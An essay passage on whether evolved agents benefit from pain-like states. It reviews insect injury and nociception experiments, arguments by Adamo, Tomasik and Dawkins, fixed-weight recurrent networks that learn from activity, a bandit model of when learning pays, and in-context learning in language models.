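Some insects protect their injuries. Injured crickets have groomed the wound instead of feeding or mating. When a velvet ant stings a mantis, the mantis lets go and grooms the sting site.

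Stories about insects that carry on as normal after injury are harder to assess, because they are anecdotes and nobody had counted how often such things happen. Researchers who did count found that only 0.63% of badly injured black soldier fly larvae tried to eat their own wounds. In the wild, female mantises eat males in only a minority of matings, and males try to avoid females that look hungry. In *Six-legged suffering*, Ireland (2025) reports Barrett's further point that people notice and write down these cases because they are unusual. An ant with an injured leg may also not need to limp, because it weighs only a few milligrams and has five other legs.

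A male mantis that goes on mating while the female eats him may still be sensitive to damage. Gibbons and Sarlak (2020) suggest in *Inhibition of pain or response to injury in invertebrates and vertebrates* that something may be suppressing the damage signal or the response to it. We would expect this if mating took priority, as eating did for the male fish that Giske and colleagues evolved. A male already in the female's grip may have more to gain by finishing than by trying to get away. This explanation is plausible, but it fits almost any failure to respond, so researchers need to test whether the same insect responds to the same damage when less is at stake.

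Barrett and Fischer cite a 2022 review that found strong evidence of learning from harmful stimuli in five of the six insect orders it covered. This counts against the remaining claim, that insect behaviour is too inflexible for pain to be worth having. Fruit flies learn to avoid a harmless shape that experimenters have paired with heat, even with distractions present. Insects can also reverse what they have learned and connect a cue with harm that follows after a delay.

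This reply is the strongest objection to the 1984 argument, but it also makes insects a worse model for agents that cannot learn. If pain is useful to a fly because the fly can learn from it, a controller with fixed weights and no memory would not benefit in that way. For such a controller, the relevant question is whether damage signals help insects in any other way.

### Hot feeders and sweet food

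Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees would tolerate heat for better food. They let 41 bees, one at a time, into an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and each pair was marked with a different colour. All the feeders were at room temperature at first. After a break, the experimenters heated the two feeders that always held 40% to 55 °C, which is noxious to bees.

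When all four feeders held 40% sugar, the share of feeding at two of them fell from 0.5 to 0.3 once those two were heated. The bees used the hot feeders more when the cool ones held weaker solutions. The evidence that heat changed the effect of sugar concentration was fairly weak (p = 0.039, 32 bees), so the experiment is worth repeating with more bees.

A rule like the one for the agent at the hot strip could produce this trade-off. Suppose a bee treats the heat as if it took away 15 percentage points of sugar:

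value of hot feeder = 40 − 15 = 25

An agent with a fixed penalty for heat would choose the hot feeder over a cool one with 10% or 20% sugar, but not over one with 30% or 40%. The real bees' choices shifted more gradually, but their heat signal could work the same way, with selection setting the penalty in advance.

However, the bees had to learn where the sugar was. They cannot detect its concentration without tasting it, and they landed without feeding 2.45 times on the first trip but only 1.09 times on the last. Gibbons and colleagues infer that the bees relied on remembered colours or positions, and therefore that the trade-off took place in the brain and not in the sense organs. They regard this as consistent with pain but not proof of it. The trade-off would still be useful to an agent that cannot learn, because it would work equally well if the agent could smell the sugar directly.

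Fruit flies make a similar trade-off, crossing an electrified barrier at a higher voltage for alcohol than for sugar. But a damage signal can also stop an animal from eating when it needs food to survive. In a 2025 Asterisk article, Fischer describes flies that a team in Korea had given the human receptor for capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. Ordinary flies cannot feel its burn and readily eat food that contains it. After 18 hours without food, the altered flies took a sip of the spiked food, ran off and rubbed their mouthparts. They eventually starved to death rather than eat any more.

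This experiment is close to a removal test with a negative result, because a fly would be better off without the receptor in a world where the only food contained capsaicin. The flies had inherited a strong response to signals from their nociceptors, and in their ancestors' environment those signals usually meant damage. The experiment also makes it hard to maintain that insects keep feeding no matter what happens to them.

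### Tending an injury

*In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) noted that there were no reports of bees persistently grooming a body part because it was injured. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) looked for similar behaviour in 82 bumblebees. They touched one antenna of some bees with a soldering iron heated to 65 °C, touched others with an unheated iron, and left a control group untouched.

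| Grooming in the first two minutes | Touched antenna | Other antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Hot iron | 6.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Cold iron | 1.19 seconds | 0.55 seconds |

Bees touched with the hot iron clearly directed their grooming at the antenna that had been touched, but the effect of heat was brief. Over the full 25 minutes of observation, bees in both groups groomed the touched antenna more than the other one, and the iron's heat made no detectable difference.

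Gibbons and colleagues argue that this was more than a local reflex, because signals from a bee's antenna go directly to its brain. They add that frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords can move a leg towards the place where something is hurting them, but only roughly. The frog and dog studies are old and lacked proper controls, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

The heat-triggered state behind the grooming barely meets the definition of pain-like used for evolved agents. Its use is unknown. The experimenters touched the bees only briefly, at a temperature that does them no lasting harm, so there was no wound for grooming to protect. To apply the removal test, someone would have to prevent injured bees from grooming and see whether they foraged less or died sooner.

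### Lasting sensitivity without a lesson

Work on fruit flies bears more directly on inherited behaviour, because the insects respond differently after an injury without learning what caused it. In *Cytokine Signaling Mediates UV-Induced Nociceptive Sensitization in Drosophila Larvae*, Babcock, Landry and Galko (2009) damaged the skin of larvae with ultraviolet light. The larvae then reacted more strongly to harmful heat and also reacted to mild heat that they normally ignore. The new sensitivity to mild heat depends on a protein that dying skin cells release, which acts on the nociceptors.

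The sensitivity also normally fades within about a day. In *Drosophila Insulin receptor regulates the persistence of injury-induced nociceptive sensitization*, Im, Patel and colleagues (2018) found that larvae responded much more than usual to a 43 °C probe eight hours after the damage, but were back to normal within a day. In larvae whose sensory neurons made too little of the insulin receptor, the sensitivity began normally but did not go away. When the receptor was kept permanently active, the sensitivity hardly developed. Wang, Lopez-Bellido and colleagues (2023), in *The insulin receptor regulates the persistence of mechanical nociceptive sensitization*, found much the same for touch. Larvae became over-sensitive within four hours and, unless they lacked the receptor, had nearly recovered after 24.

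So a larva inherits the machinery that turns the state on and off, and its experience determines only when that machinery runs. As with the injured squid, the state counts as lifetime learning in the broad sense while it lasts, but the larva has not associated the injury with any place, smell or colour. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the larva would know to move away if the ultraviolet lamp came back on.

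Adult flies can stay sensitive for much longer. Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, amputated one middle leg from each fly and later put the flies on a surface and gradually warmed it. Uninjured flies jump to escape at 42 °C but mostly ignore 38 °C. The injured flies behaved normally for two days, but by the fifth day they were jumping at 38 °C. The effect peaked on the seventh day and was still present after 21 days. *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* (2026) also found that flies became sensitive to harmless heat after the same injury.

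The injured flies walked as fast as uninjured ones, and the two groups differed only when the experimenters warmed the floor. Anyone who had only watched the flies would have concluded that the injury had made no difference, as Eisemann and colleagues did about other insects.

A fixed-weight agent could have the same shift in its threshold if its body reported the injury. Let the injury reading be 1 after an amputation and 0 otherwise:

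escape if temperature + 4 × injury ≥ 42

The uninjured agent leaves at 42 °C and the injured one at 38 °C, although the weight of 4 never changes. In the fly, by contrast, about 40% of the GABA-releasing neurons disappeared from part of the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, after the amputation. With fewer neurons to inhibit it, the escape circuit responded more readily. The flies' genes control this process too, and when Khuong and colleagues blocked the death of those neurons, the injured flies did not become sensitive.

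Experimenters can therefore already remove the state and leave the injury in place, as the removal test requires, but they have not yet measured what the flies lose. Khuong and colleagues suggest that heightened vigilance helps an injured insect survive. The squid experiment makes this plausible, but it remains a guess in flies until someone compares how well injured flies with and without the state survive around a predator.

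### Adamo's cheaper circuit

The biologist Shelley Adamo accepts that insects respond to damage in ways far more complex than a reflex, but doubts that they feel anything. In *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (2019), she argues that the disadvantages of feeling pain would outweigh the benefits for an insect.

Pain-like states would use resources because they require neurons and connections between them. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons in its brain, so even 100 extra neurons for a minimal experience of pain would increase the resources the brain needs by 0.1%. Adamo thinks 100 is implausibly few, given that a lobster uses about 30 just to keep two rhythms going in its gut. Neurons can do several jobs at once, which would reduce the extra resources needed, but not to zero.

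By contrast, Adamo points to machines that behave as insects do. Parisi and Petrosino evolved a robot to eat while avoiding a predator. A robotic rat, whose programmers gave it "discomfort" when wet, learned to find its way out of a water maze as a real rat does. Characters in the video game *Fallout 4* limp and guard their wounds. If simple circuits can produce such behaviour without subjective experience, selection should favour them over anything that uses more resources.

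Adamo also warns against reading too much into learning. Dogs given shocks they cannot escape later have trouble learning to avoid shocks they could escape, and psychologists have used this "learned helplessness" as a model of depression. A cockroach's leg attached to a cluster of about 1,000 neurons shows a similar effect. Adamo writes that either the cluster can be depressed or learned helplessness in insects needs no psychological experience.

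The 0.1% figure is only a small obstacle by itself. If the brain used a tenth of a fly's energy, 100 extra neurons would raise the fly's total needs by about 0.01%. Selection can act on very small differences in a large population, but an equally small benefit would offset the extra energy use. The argument therefore depends on the neurons having no benefit, and Adamo relies on the machines to support that claim.

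The machines show that the behaviour is possible without a felt state only if we assume, as most people do, that they feel nothing. But they are good evidence that pain-like states are useful. The robotic rat solves the maze because of its "discomfort" signal, and the emotional circuit helped Parisi and Petrosino's robots. Adamo and her critics disagree about whether insects have a use for feeling pain, but the evidence on both sides suggests that insects have a use for pain-like states.

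The economy argument is also difficult to confine to insects. In Asterisk, Fischer replies that neuroscientists will eventually be able to explain human behaviour without mentioning experience, and that this won't show that humans cannot suffer. Adamo could answer that an extra neuron is proportionately about a million times less of a burden for us than for a fly. That would help explain how humans could sustain a useless feeling, but it wouldn't show that the feeling is useful. And if feeling comes with the right kind of circuit instead of requiring additional neurons, an insect that needs the circuit would save no neurons by lacking feeling.

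Adamo's anatomical argument is more specific to insects, and Adamo considers it more important. In humans, pain seems to require a network that combines sensation, emotion and memory. In insects, signals of damage go to two centres, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, which have few output neurons and no direct connections to each other. Ireland reports that newer maps of the fly brain do show connections between regions that process harmful stimuli. This weakens the claim that the parts are isolated, but nobody knows how much connection even minimal pain would need.

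### Less time to heal, less to lose

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik quotes an article by Debbie Hadley arguing that insects are pre-programmed and die too soon to gain much by learning from pain. The essay gives two other reasons why a short life might reduce the need for pain, and both would apply even to an animal that learned nothing.

A short-lived animal has less to lose by risking death. Suppose that food beside a predator is worth one extra offspring but brings a 20% risk of death. An animal that can otherwise expect ten more offspring would lose two on average by taking the risk, so it should stay away. An animal that can expect only two more would lose 0.4 on average, so it should go for the food. Brazilian fig wasps, which live for a day or two as adults, fight to the death over figs in which to lay their eggs.

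Rest also takes time. Suppose an injury cuts an animal's daily output to 80% of normal and ten days of complete rest would cure it. With 100 days to live, the animal gets 90 days' worth of output if it rests and 80 if it carries on. With 20 days to live, it gets 10 if it rests and 16 if it carries on. Rest is worthwhile only when more than 50 days remain. An ant that walks on a broken leg may therefore be doing the best it can, and a strong urge to rest would make it worse off.

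These calculations concern what an animal should do, and inferring how much anything hurts takes a further step. Tomasik points out that recklessness could come from weak pain or from strong pleasure. For example, the small agent that weights hunger by 1 and damage by 2 becomes bolder if we either halve the weight on damage or double the weight on hunger. Both changes lead to identical choices, so we can't tell from its behaviour which weight changed.

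An injury can also be as serious for a short-lived animal as for a long-lived one, relative to the offspring it could still have. Losing 10% of its expected future offspring reduces a cockroach's fitness by the same proportion as it would a monkey's. Reducing Suffering adds that no animal can learn from its own death, so the benefits of learning don't directly limit how much dying hurts.

The injured fruit flies are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the lifespan argument, which is that short-lived animals have no use for long after-effects of injury. Their sensitivity had appeared by the fifth day after the injury and lasted for at least another 16 days, a substantial part of a fruit fly's life. If the argument were right, one would expect selection to have shortened this period, as it apparently has in larvae. But sensitivity differs from rest, since the flies still moved at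 full speed and were only quicker to leave a warm surface. A short-lived animal could benefit from reacting faster to possible harm even if it had little use for resting while it healed.

Selection may preserve the ability to learn even when learning becomes less useful. Tomasik argues that an animal that already has the machinery for learning loses little by keeping it, unless it uses much energy or interferes with reflexes. Whether an animal lives long enough to benefit from what it learns depends on how quickly it learns and how often the danger returns.

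### Would slow learners need stronger pain?

The biologist Richard Dawkins comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about simple animals. In the Big Think interview *Is Animal Cruelty the New Slavery?* (2011), he suggests that a clever species might need less pain because it can work out what to avoid, while an unintelligent one might need a "massive wallop of pain" to learn the same lesson. His point is about slow learners in particular, and he is unsure how far to take it.

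The idea is easiest to see in a simple learning rule:

change in avoidance = learning rate × strength of pain

If an animal's avoidance has to rise by 6 to keep it safe, a fast learner with a rate of 0.6 needs a pain of 10, while a slow learner with a rate of 0.1 needs a pain of 60. But selection could produce the same behaviour by raising the learning rate instead of the pain. Dawkins's suggestion that slow learners need more pain therefore works only if something keeps the learning rate low, such as a lack of room in a small brain.

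An agent with a learning rate of zero cannot learn from pain, however strong the pain is. The suggestion about slow learners therefore gives no reason for such an agent to have pain as a learning signal. It may not apply to fruit flies either, since they can learn to avoid an odour after one shock and so are not slow learners.

Lifespan and learning speed don't always go together (octopuses learn well but die young), so both ideas can be tested. Experimenters could compare species or bred strains that differ in lifespan but learn equally fast, and others that live equally long but learn at different speeds. For each, they could measure how much sugar an animal gives up to avoid a given degree of heat, adjusted for how much damage the heat would do. If lifespan is what matters, the shorter-lived animals should give up less. If Dawkins is right, the slower learners should react more strongly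 from the first burn, before they have learned anything.

Learning speed would have to be measured on a task that does not involve harm. Otherwise, animals that felt the heat more strongly might learn faster for that reason, which would hide the pattern Dawkins expects. *Genotypic trade-off between appetitive and aversive capacities in honeybees* has a suitable design, since it measured responses to heat and to sugar, and learning about both, in the same 226 bees. The share of bees that extended their stings rose from 17% to 96% as the temperature increased, so their heat responses vary enough to compare with how quickly each bee learned about sugar. This comparison could show how strongly a bee responds to heat, though not, by Tomasik's argument about the two weights, how much the heat hurts.

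## Networks that learn without changing their weights

A fruit fly can learn from one electric shock, and neuroscientists mostly explain such learning by changes in the connections between neurons. An artificial agent whose connection weights never change can also learn if its network is recurrent, meaning that it feeds some of its activity back into itself. That activity can outlast the event that started it and affect what the agent does much later. Such an agent could therefore learn from a pain signal, even though selection alone set its weights.

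### A memory made of activity

The small agent with one drive to feed and another to retreat had no memory, so it went back to eating where it had been damaged as soon as the damage stopped. Suppose it gets one more unit, whose activity feeds back into itself:

- memory at the next step = 0.9 × memory now + 3 × damage now
- drive to feed = 1 × hunger
- drive to retreat = 2 × damage + 1 × memory

One step of damage sets the memory to 3. If hunger stays at 1, the agent avoids food until the memory drops below 1, which takes another 11 steps. The damage has changed the agent's behaviour without changing its weights. If the loop had a weight of 1 instead of 0.9, the memory would never fade, and the agent would not eat again until its hunger rose above 3. Selection can therefore adjust how long the memory lasts by adjusting that one weight.

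The agent avoids all food for a while because its memory doesn't record where the damage happened. To avoid only one place, it would need a memory unit that damage can affect only while the agent is there. Avoiding ten dangerous places this way would take ten such units, and the agent would have to inherit all of them.

### Food or poison

Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003), in *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and Without Adaptive Synapses*, evolved simulated robots that had to find out whether the items around them were safe to eat. They compared recurrent networks with fixed weights to networks that also inherited rules for changing their weights. Stanley's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification* (2004), gives the details.

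A robot began each trial in the middle of a field with eight items, all of the same type (A or B) and either all food or all poison. Its sensors could tell the types apart, but either type could be poisonous, so the robot had to eat one item to find out. Eating poison switched on a pain sensor for 20 of the trial's 750 steps, and eating food did the same for a pleasure sensor. Each network went through eight trials, two for every combination of type and edibility. The program cleared the network's activity before each trial, so the robot could not use what it had learned in earlier trials.

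Fitness was 32, plus the number of food items eaten, minus the number of poisonous ones. With four food trials and four poison trials, the main strategies score as follows:

| Strategy | Food eaten | Poison eaten | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat nothing | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Eat everything | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Eat one item and stop if it causes pain | 32 | 4 | 60 |

A robot that eats everything does no better than one that never eats. If a successful robot's pain input were stuck at zero and it went on to eat all the poison, its fitness would fall from 60 to 32, so by the removal test the signal is worth 28 points. The signal isn't indispensable, though, because a robot without a pain sensor could have evolved to stop eating whenever a meal brought no pleasure.

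In a typical fixed-weight solution, the unit that turns the robot left excites itself and stays on even with little sensor input. Only a strong inhibitory signal from the pain sensor can switch it off, as happens after a poisonous meal. The right-turn unit then stays on only if an item is straight ahead. The robot spins until it faces away from the items, then drives across open ground to a wall, where it gathers nothing more. Stanley found that this network could still do the task without any of its hidden units, although it took longer.

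A 20-step signal thus kept the robot from eating poison for the rest of the trial, so it played the teaching role in a network whose weights never change. Being at the wall probably helped, since the robot was far from most of the items there and needed less memory to avoid them. But the robot went to the wall because it had eaten poison, and a robot that had eaten food kept foraging.

### Fixed weights against changing ones

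All five runs with fixed weights found a reliable solution within 350 generations, and the fastest took 250. Only three of the five runs with changing weights succeeded within 500 generations, and the fastest took 350. Five runs of each kind are too few to show a difference in reliability, since chance would produce a split this uneven about 44% of the time if both kinds were equally reliable. The evidence for a difference in speed is stronger, because the fixed-weight networks needed significantly fewer generations (p < 0.05) once Stanley allowed for restarting the failed runs.

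According to Stanley, the task had an easy solution that networks with changing weights could not reach. That solution, a self-exciting output unit, works only if its connections stay fixed. In networks with changing weights, the weights were already shifting early in evolution, so the solutions that evolved had to involve much of the network. In one such network, the weights of 16 connections, or 22% of the total, changed in opposite directions depending on whether the robot had eaten food or poison.

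The advantage of fixed weights doesn't extend to every task. Blynel and Floreano (2002), in *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, found that networks with fixed and changing weights performed about equally on two tasks, but those with changing weights coped better when the experimenters altered the robot's situation after evolution had finished. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) describes a harder problem, in which an evolved network had to learn new tasks from error signals. The network succeeded when its weights could change, but with fixed weights the same small network failed even on the tasks it had evolved on. A recurrent network with fixed weights can in theory compute almost anything, but a small one has little capacity for storing memories.

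In the student report *Evolving Adaptive Intelligence Using NeuroEvolution with Temporal Difference Methods*, Tucker objects that the poison task hardly tests adaptation, because the robot only needs to remember which of a few possible worlds it is in, and selection has already produced a response to each. Tucker argues that the real difficulty is adapting to changes nobody could have listed in advance, and expects networks that change their weights to handle those better.

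This is a fair description of the robot, which can learn only one fact, whether the present items are poisonous. Ng would probably class it with the pre-programmed conditioning that involves no real choice. But the robot does not inherit that fact and can learn it only by eating something. If a teaching signal had to be able to teach everything, many animals would not have one either. Rats easily connect stomach illness with a taste but not with a light or a sound. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* uses this example to show that selection tunes animals to learn some things more readily than others.

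### Learning from something other than pain

Learning in a fixed-weight network doesn't require a pain signal. In 1994, Yamauchi and Beer showed that continuous-time recurrent networks, in which each unit changes at its own speed, could learn to produce short sequences of ones and zeros without changing their weights. The pair also worked on a task in which a robot had to learn what a landmark meant. According to Tuci, Harvey and Quinn, in *Evolving integrated controllers for autonomous learning robots using dynamic neural networks*, Yamauchi and Beer tried to evolve one network for the whole of a learned behaviour but failed. They then evolved separate modules and gave the agent a hard-wired reinforcement signal.

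In *Evolving fixed-weight networks for learning robots* (2002), Tuci, Quinn and Harvey used a version of the landmark task in which a robot had to approach a light in some environments and avoid it in others, depending on where a rewarding zone was. They report in *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour* (2003) that a single network with fixed weights could combine learned behaviour with simple reactions, without separate modules or an external reinforcement signal. Selection can therefore produce an agent that learns from ordinary sensor readings, and such an agent need not contain anything that marks outcomes as good or bad.

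Blynel (2003), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, traced this kind of learning to a single unit. A simulated robot started at the bottom of a T-shaped maze with a reward zone in one arm. It had five trials with the zone in the same place, and its network kept its activity from one trial to the next. The first trial lasted 360 steps, long enough to search both arms, and the others lasted 180. In six of ten evolutionary runs, the best robots reached the maximum score. They explored on the first trial, then went straight to the zone on the other four.

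Each unit's state drifted towards the total of its inputs at a speed set by a time constant τ (tau):

new state = old state + (1/τ) × (total input − old state)

The largest time constant (τ) that Blynel allowed in the maze was 50. With no input, a unit with this time constant loses 2% of its state per step and has less than 3% left after 180 steps. Slow fading alone would hardly have preserved the location through a later trial, so the network's loops must have helped maintain it.

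In one successful network, a hidden unit finished the first trial with a state of −1.27 when the reward was on the left and 2.11 when it was on the right. Blynel then set that unit by hand at the start of 51 fresh trials, using values from −2.5 to 2.5. Although the robot had no earlier trial to remember, it turned left whenever the value was below −0.3 and right whenever it was above −0.1.

That memory is not pain-like, since it only records a direction. Blynel's maze did have a poison zone in the arm opposite the reward on every trial but the first. A robot that touched it died at once, so the poison selected strongly for remembering the rewarded arm, but the robot could not learn anything from touching it. Stanley's robots survived their first poisonous meal, so a signal about it could still help them.

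### When the last reward becomes an input

Machine-learning researchers later produced the same kind of learning on purpose. In memory-based meta-learning, a slow outer process adjusts the weights of a recurrent network over many related tasks, until the network can learn a new task of the same family with its weights frozen. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes a well-known example from 2018 by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and others. Their network repeatedly chose between two actions, each with an unknown probability of reward. After a fixed number of choices, it got a new pair of actions with new probabilities. After the network had trained on many pairs, the experimenters fixed its weights and gave it another. It still learned which action was better, using only the activity in its loops.

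This works because the network receives the reward as an input on the next step, usually along with its own last action. During training, a program also uses the reward to change the weights, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, but the network still receives the reward. If a trained network chooses the left-hand action and gets no reward, its next input includes both facts, and its activity moves towards a state in which it is more likely to choose right.

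A meta-learned network receives its reward as an input for as long as it runs, unlike the frozen Atari networks, which never received theirs. Holding that input constant would prevent the network from learning which action brings reward. The input also resembles pain more than a prediction error does in one respect, because a reward of −3 still arrives as −3 when the network fully expects it.

### A teaching signal or mere data

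A negative number at an input isn't enough to make a pain-like state. Tucker's simplified version of the poison task gave the network its last reward through a sensor that could not go below zero. A reward of 1 arrived as 1, a reward of 0 as 0.5 and a reward of −1 as 0, so the worst outcome produced no activity in the sensor. If Tucker had reversed the scale, evolution could have found the same behaviour with different weights. Blynel likewise points out that the signal from the reward zone was a sensory input like any other.

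Whether the input is pain-like depends on what it does inside the network. Suppose an agent burns itself on a patch of floor and receives −3. One network might treat the burn only as evidence that the patch is hot, so the agent avoids the patch while it has no use for heat but goes back if the room turns cold. In another network, the burn might trigger a pain-like state that stops the agent from feeding, drives it away and makes it reluctant to return even when it needs the warmth. An experimenter could distinguish the two networks by cooling the room.

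By this standard, Stanley's fixed-weight solution has a pain-like state. Its pain sensor directly shuts off part of the foraging behaviour, and the robot gives up on the whole field. During evolution, each field contained only one kind of item, so giving up was always right. In a mixed field with one poisonous item and seven edible ones, the same circuit would probably send the robot to the wall if it ate the poisonous item first. A network in which the bite affected only the response to that item would go on to eat the other seven.

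Many networks will fall in between. An agent might lower its estimate of a patch's value after being burned there, and always avoid places with low estimates. The lowered estimate is then a state that damage triggers and that makes the agent avoid the cause. It meets the definition about as weakly as a withdrawal reflex does.

### The price of finding out

Even an agent with a good teaching signal may be better off not learning. It has to risk the bad outcome before it can learn anything from the signal, and then live long enough to benefit from what it learned. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when the risk is worthwhile, using a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers.

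An agent's life consists of T pulls, each on one of two arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. At the start of each life, the program draws the risky arm's mean reward, μ (mu), from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ_p. This mean stays fixed for that life, but each pull of the risky arm gives μ plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ_l. A larger σ_p makes the risky arm's mean vary more from one life to the next, and a larger σ_l makes it harder for the agent to learn μ from its pulls.

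The agent makes n trial pulls of the risky arm, estimates its mean and then uses whichever arm looks better for the rest of its life. Its expected total is:

expected total = −n + (T − n) × E[μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

The first term is the average loss from the trial pulls, which is 1 per pull. In the second, μ̂ is the agent's estimate, p(μ̂ > 0) is the chance that the risky arm looks better under that estimate, and E is the average over all the worlds the agent might be in. The best number of trial pulls, n*, is the value of n that maximises the total. If n* is 0, the agent should stick to the safe arm from the start.

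The estimate combines what the agent inherits with what it observes:

μ̂ = (−1/σ_p² + n × r̄/σ_l²) / (1/σ_p² + n/σ_l²)

Here r̄ is the average payoff of the trial pulls, and −1 is the inherited expectation. When payoffs are noisier, the agent gives its own experience less weight relative to that expectation.

Suppose that σ_p is 1 and there is no noise, so that one pull reveals μ exactly. That pull loses 1 on average. In about 84% of lives it shows that the risky arm is worse, and the agent never pulls it again. In the other 16% the risky arm is better, and its mean across those lives is about 0.53. Averaged over all lives, knowing μ adds about 0.16 × 0.53, or 0.083, per remaining pull. Making up the loss of 1 takes slightly more than 12 remaining pulls, so learning increases the average total reward only in lives of 14 pulls or more.

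The threshold depends heavily on how much the world varies between lives:

| σ_p | Lives in which the risky arm is better | Average gain per remaining pull | Shortest life in which learning pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 4 pulls |

Noise also raises the threshold. If σ_p and σ_l are both 1, the agent should continue with the risky arm after one trial only if that trial yielded more than 1. One trial then adds about 0.025 to the expected reward from each remaining pull, so learning isn't worthwhile in lives shorter than 41 pulls. In a life of 100 pulls, two trials are best. These figures assume, as the formula does, that the agent fixes the number of trials in advance. An agent that could stop after one very bad result might do slightly better.

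The formula makes the speculation Schukraft reported about short-lived animals more precise. A short life reduces the value of learning, but an animal that makes only a few decisions may still benefit from it if its environment is unpredictable enough at birth and its observations are informative enough. A long-lived animal may have no use for learning if its environment hardly varies.

### Networks that learned not to learn

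Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on the same problem. At each step a network received its last action, its last reward and the time. They trained the weights by gradient descent, so the link with evolution is an analogy. The slow training stands for selection over generations, and the T pulls stand for one lifetime. To measure how much a trained network explored, they tested it on machines whose risky arm was always worse and counted how often it pulled that arm.

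The networks' behavior largely matched the formula. Where learning was worthwhile, they tried the risky arm and then kept choosing whichever arm was better, and their internal activity settled into one of two patterns depending on which arm that was. Where learning wasn't worthwhile, they chose the safe arm every time, even in lives when the risky arm would have been better, and their activity settled into a single pattern. As T increased, learning became worthwhile over a wider range of conditions.

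Near the boundary between the two strategies, training could produce either one. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights for lives of 100 pulls, in conditions where learning was slightly better. Some of the trained networks never pulled the risky arm, and others explored and learned. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy.

A network that never pulls the risky arm never receives a bad outcome. The safe arm always pays 0, so the network's reward input is always 0. Holding that input at 0 would change nothing, so by the removal test the signal is of no use to this network. A learner with the same wiring but different weights depends on the signal completely. Whether a fixed-weight agent has a use for a teaching signal can therefore depend on where its training started.

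Evolution could get stuck in much the same way. If a mutation makes a non-learner try the risky arm now and then, the network loses 1 per pull and gains nothing unless it can also use the result. Acerbi and Parisi's organisms faced a similar problem, because a clear damage signal was useless without a strong response to it. A lineage may therefore keep avoiding risk by instinct long after learning would have served it better.

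An experiment with evolved networks is consistent with this, though its networks could change their weights. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that evolving the rules for these changes together with the networks brought no benefit when conditions shifted during a network's lifetime. It suggests that a robust built-in response may have been better than learning, given learning's drawbacks. But evolution ran for only 200 generations, which may have been too few for a good way of learning to evolve.

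Lange and Sprekeler also tried a more lifelike task, in which an agent searched a small maze for three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of 11, but neither moved during an agent's life. Agents trained for short lives walked to the small reward repeatedly. Those trained for longer lives first searched for the medium reward, and those trained for the longest lives first searched for the large one. An agent that had found the large reward took a shorter route to it on later trips. When too little time remained to reach it again, the agent went to the small one instead.

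The agents did worse when the length of their lives differed from what they had trained for. Lange and Sprekeler see this as a problem for robots. An engineer who wants a robot to adapt quickly enough to avoid damaging itself would train it for a short life, but that training favours robots that explore too little to find the best behaviour.

### Changing generations and stable lives

Biologists had reached a similar conclusion about animals. *On the Evolution of Learning* summarises a 1991 argument by Stephens, who held that learning is most valuable when conditions change between generations but stay regular within one. An inherited response is enough if conditions never change, and past experience doesn't help predict the future if they change at random from moment to moment.

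In the bandit, σ_p represents change between generations, and the fixed mean makes each life regular. Lange and Sprekeler also consider the length of life and the time it takes to learn. They conclude that evolution should build in responses that work for every individual and responses that would be worth learning but take too long to learn. Fear of a deadly snake could fit both descriptions.

Dunlap and Stephens tested the theory on fruit flies. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, they paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour for dozens of generations. They found support for the idea that the reliability of such pairings in a species' past shapes what it can learn. Lange and Sprekeler cite the same line of research as evidence that both change and predictability affect whether learning evolves.

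The fly experiments bear directly on whether pain is useful for learning, because the flies learned from a taste they found aversive. The taste was unpleasant whichever cue predicted it, but learning from it helped a fly only if the cue was reliable. An animal can therefore have a good signal of harm and still gain nothing from associating it with an unreliable colour. The taste would still be useful as an alarm, since a fly can stop eating as soon as it tastes something bad.

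### Learning from context in language models

Current language models are the most widely used networks that learn with fixed weights. Their weights normally stay the same while people use them, but a model can follow an instruction from earlier in a conversation, copy the pattern of a few examples or correct a mistake that a user has pointed out. Researchers call this in-context learning. Most language models aren't recurrent in the strict sense. For each new word, the model uses activity it has computed for all the earlier text, including its own answers, so the text carries information forward as the loops did in Stanley's robots.

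An evolution strategy passes its scores only to the training program, but a model can also receive a score in the conversation. Suppose a model has to combine 3, 5 and 9 to make 42 and answers 3 × 5 + 9. The user replies that this makes 24 and gives it a score of −1, and the model then tries (5 + 9) × 3. The reply changed what the model did next without changing its weights. If someone deletes the reply and reruns the model from the same point, any drop in accuracy measures how much the reply helped.

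For most purposes, a reply such as −1 is just data. If a user said that low scores are good in this game, a capable model would start aiming for them. A state would be much more like pain if it kept steering the model away from whatever had earned it a −1, even when the new rules made that a mistake.

Tucker's complaint about the poison task applies less to language models, because nobody has to prepare a separate memory for each possible lesson. A user can invent a rule that no one has written down before, and the model can often apply it at once. A longer conversation gives the model more time to benefit from a correction, as a larger T does in the bandit. But unless the software saves a note and puts it back into the text, a new conversation begins without the lesson, much as Stanley's robots began each trial with their activity cleared.

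## Evolved rules for changing connections

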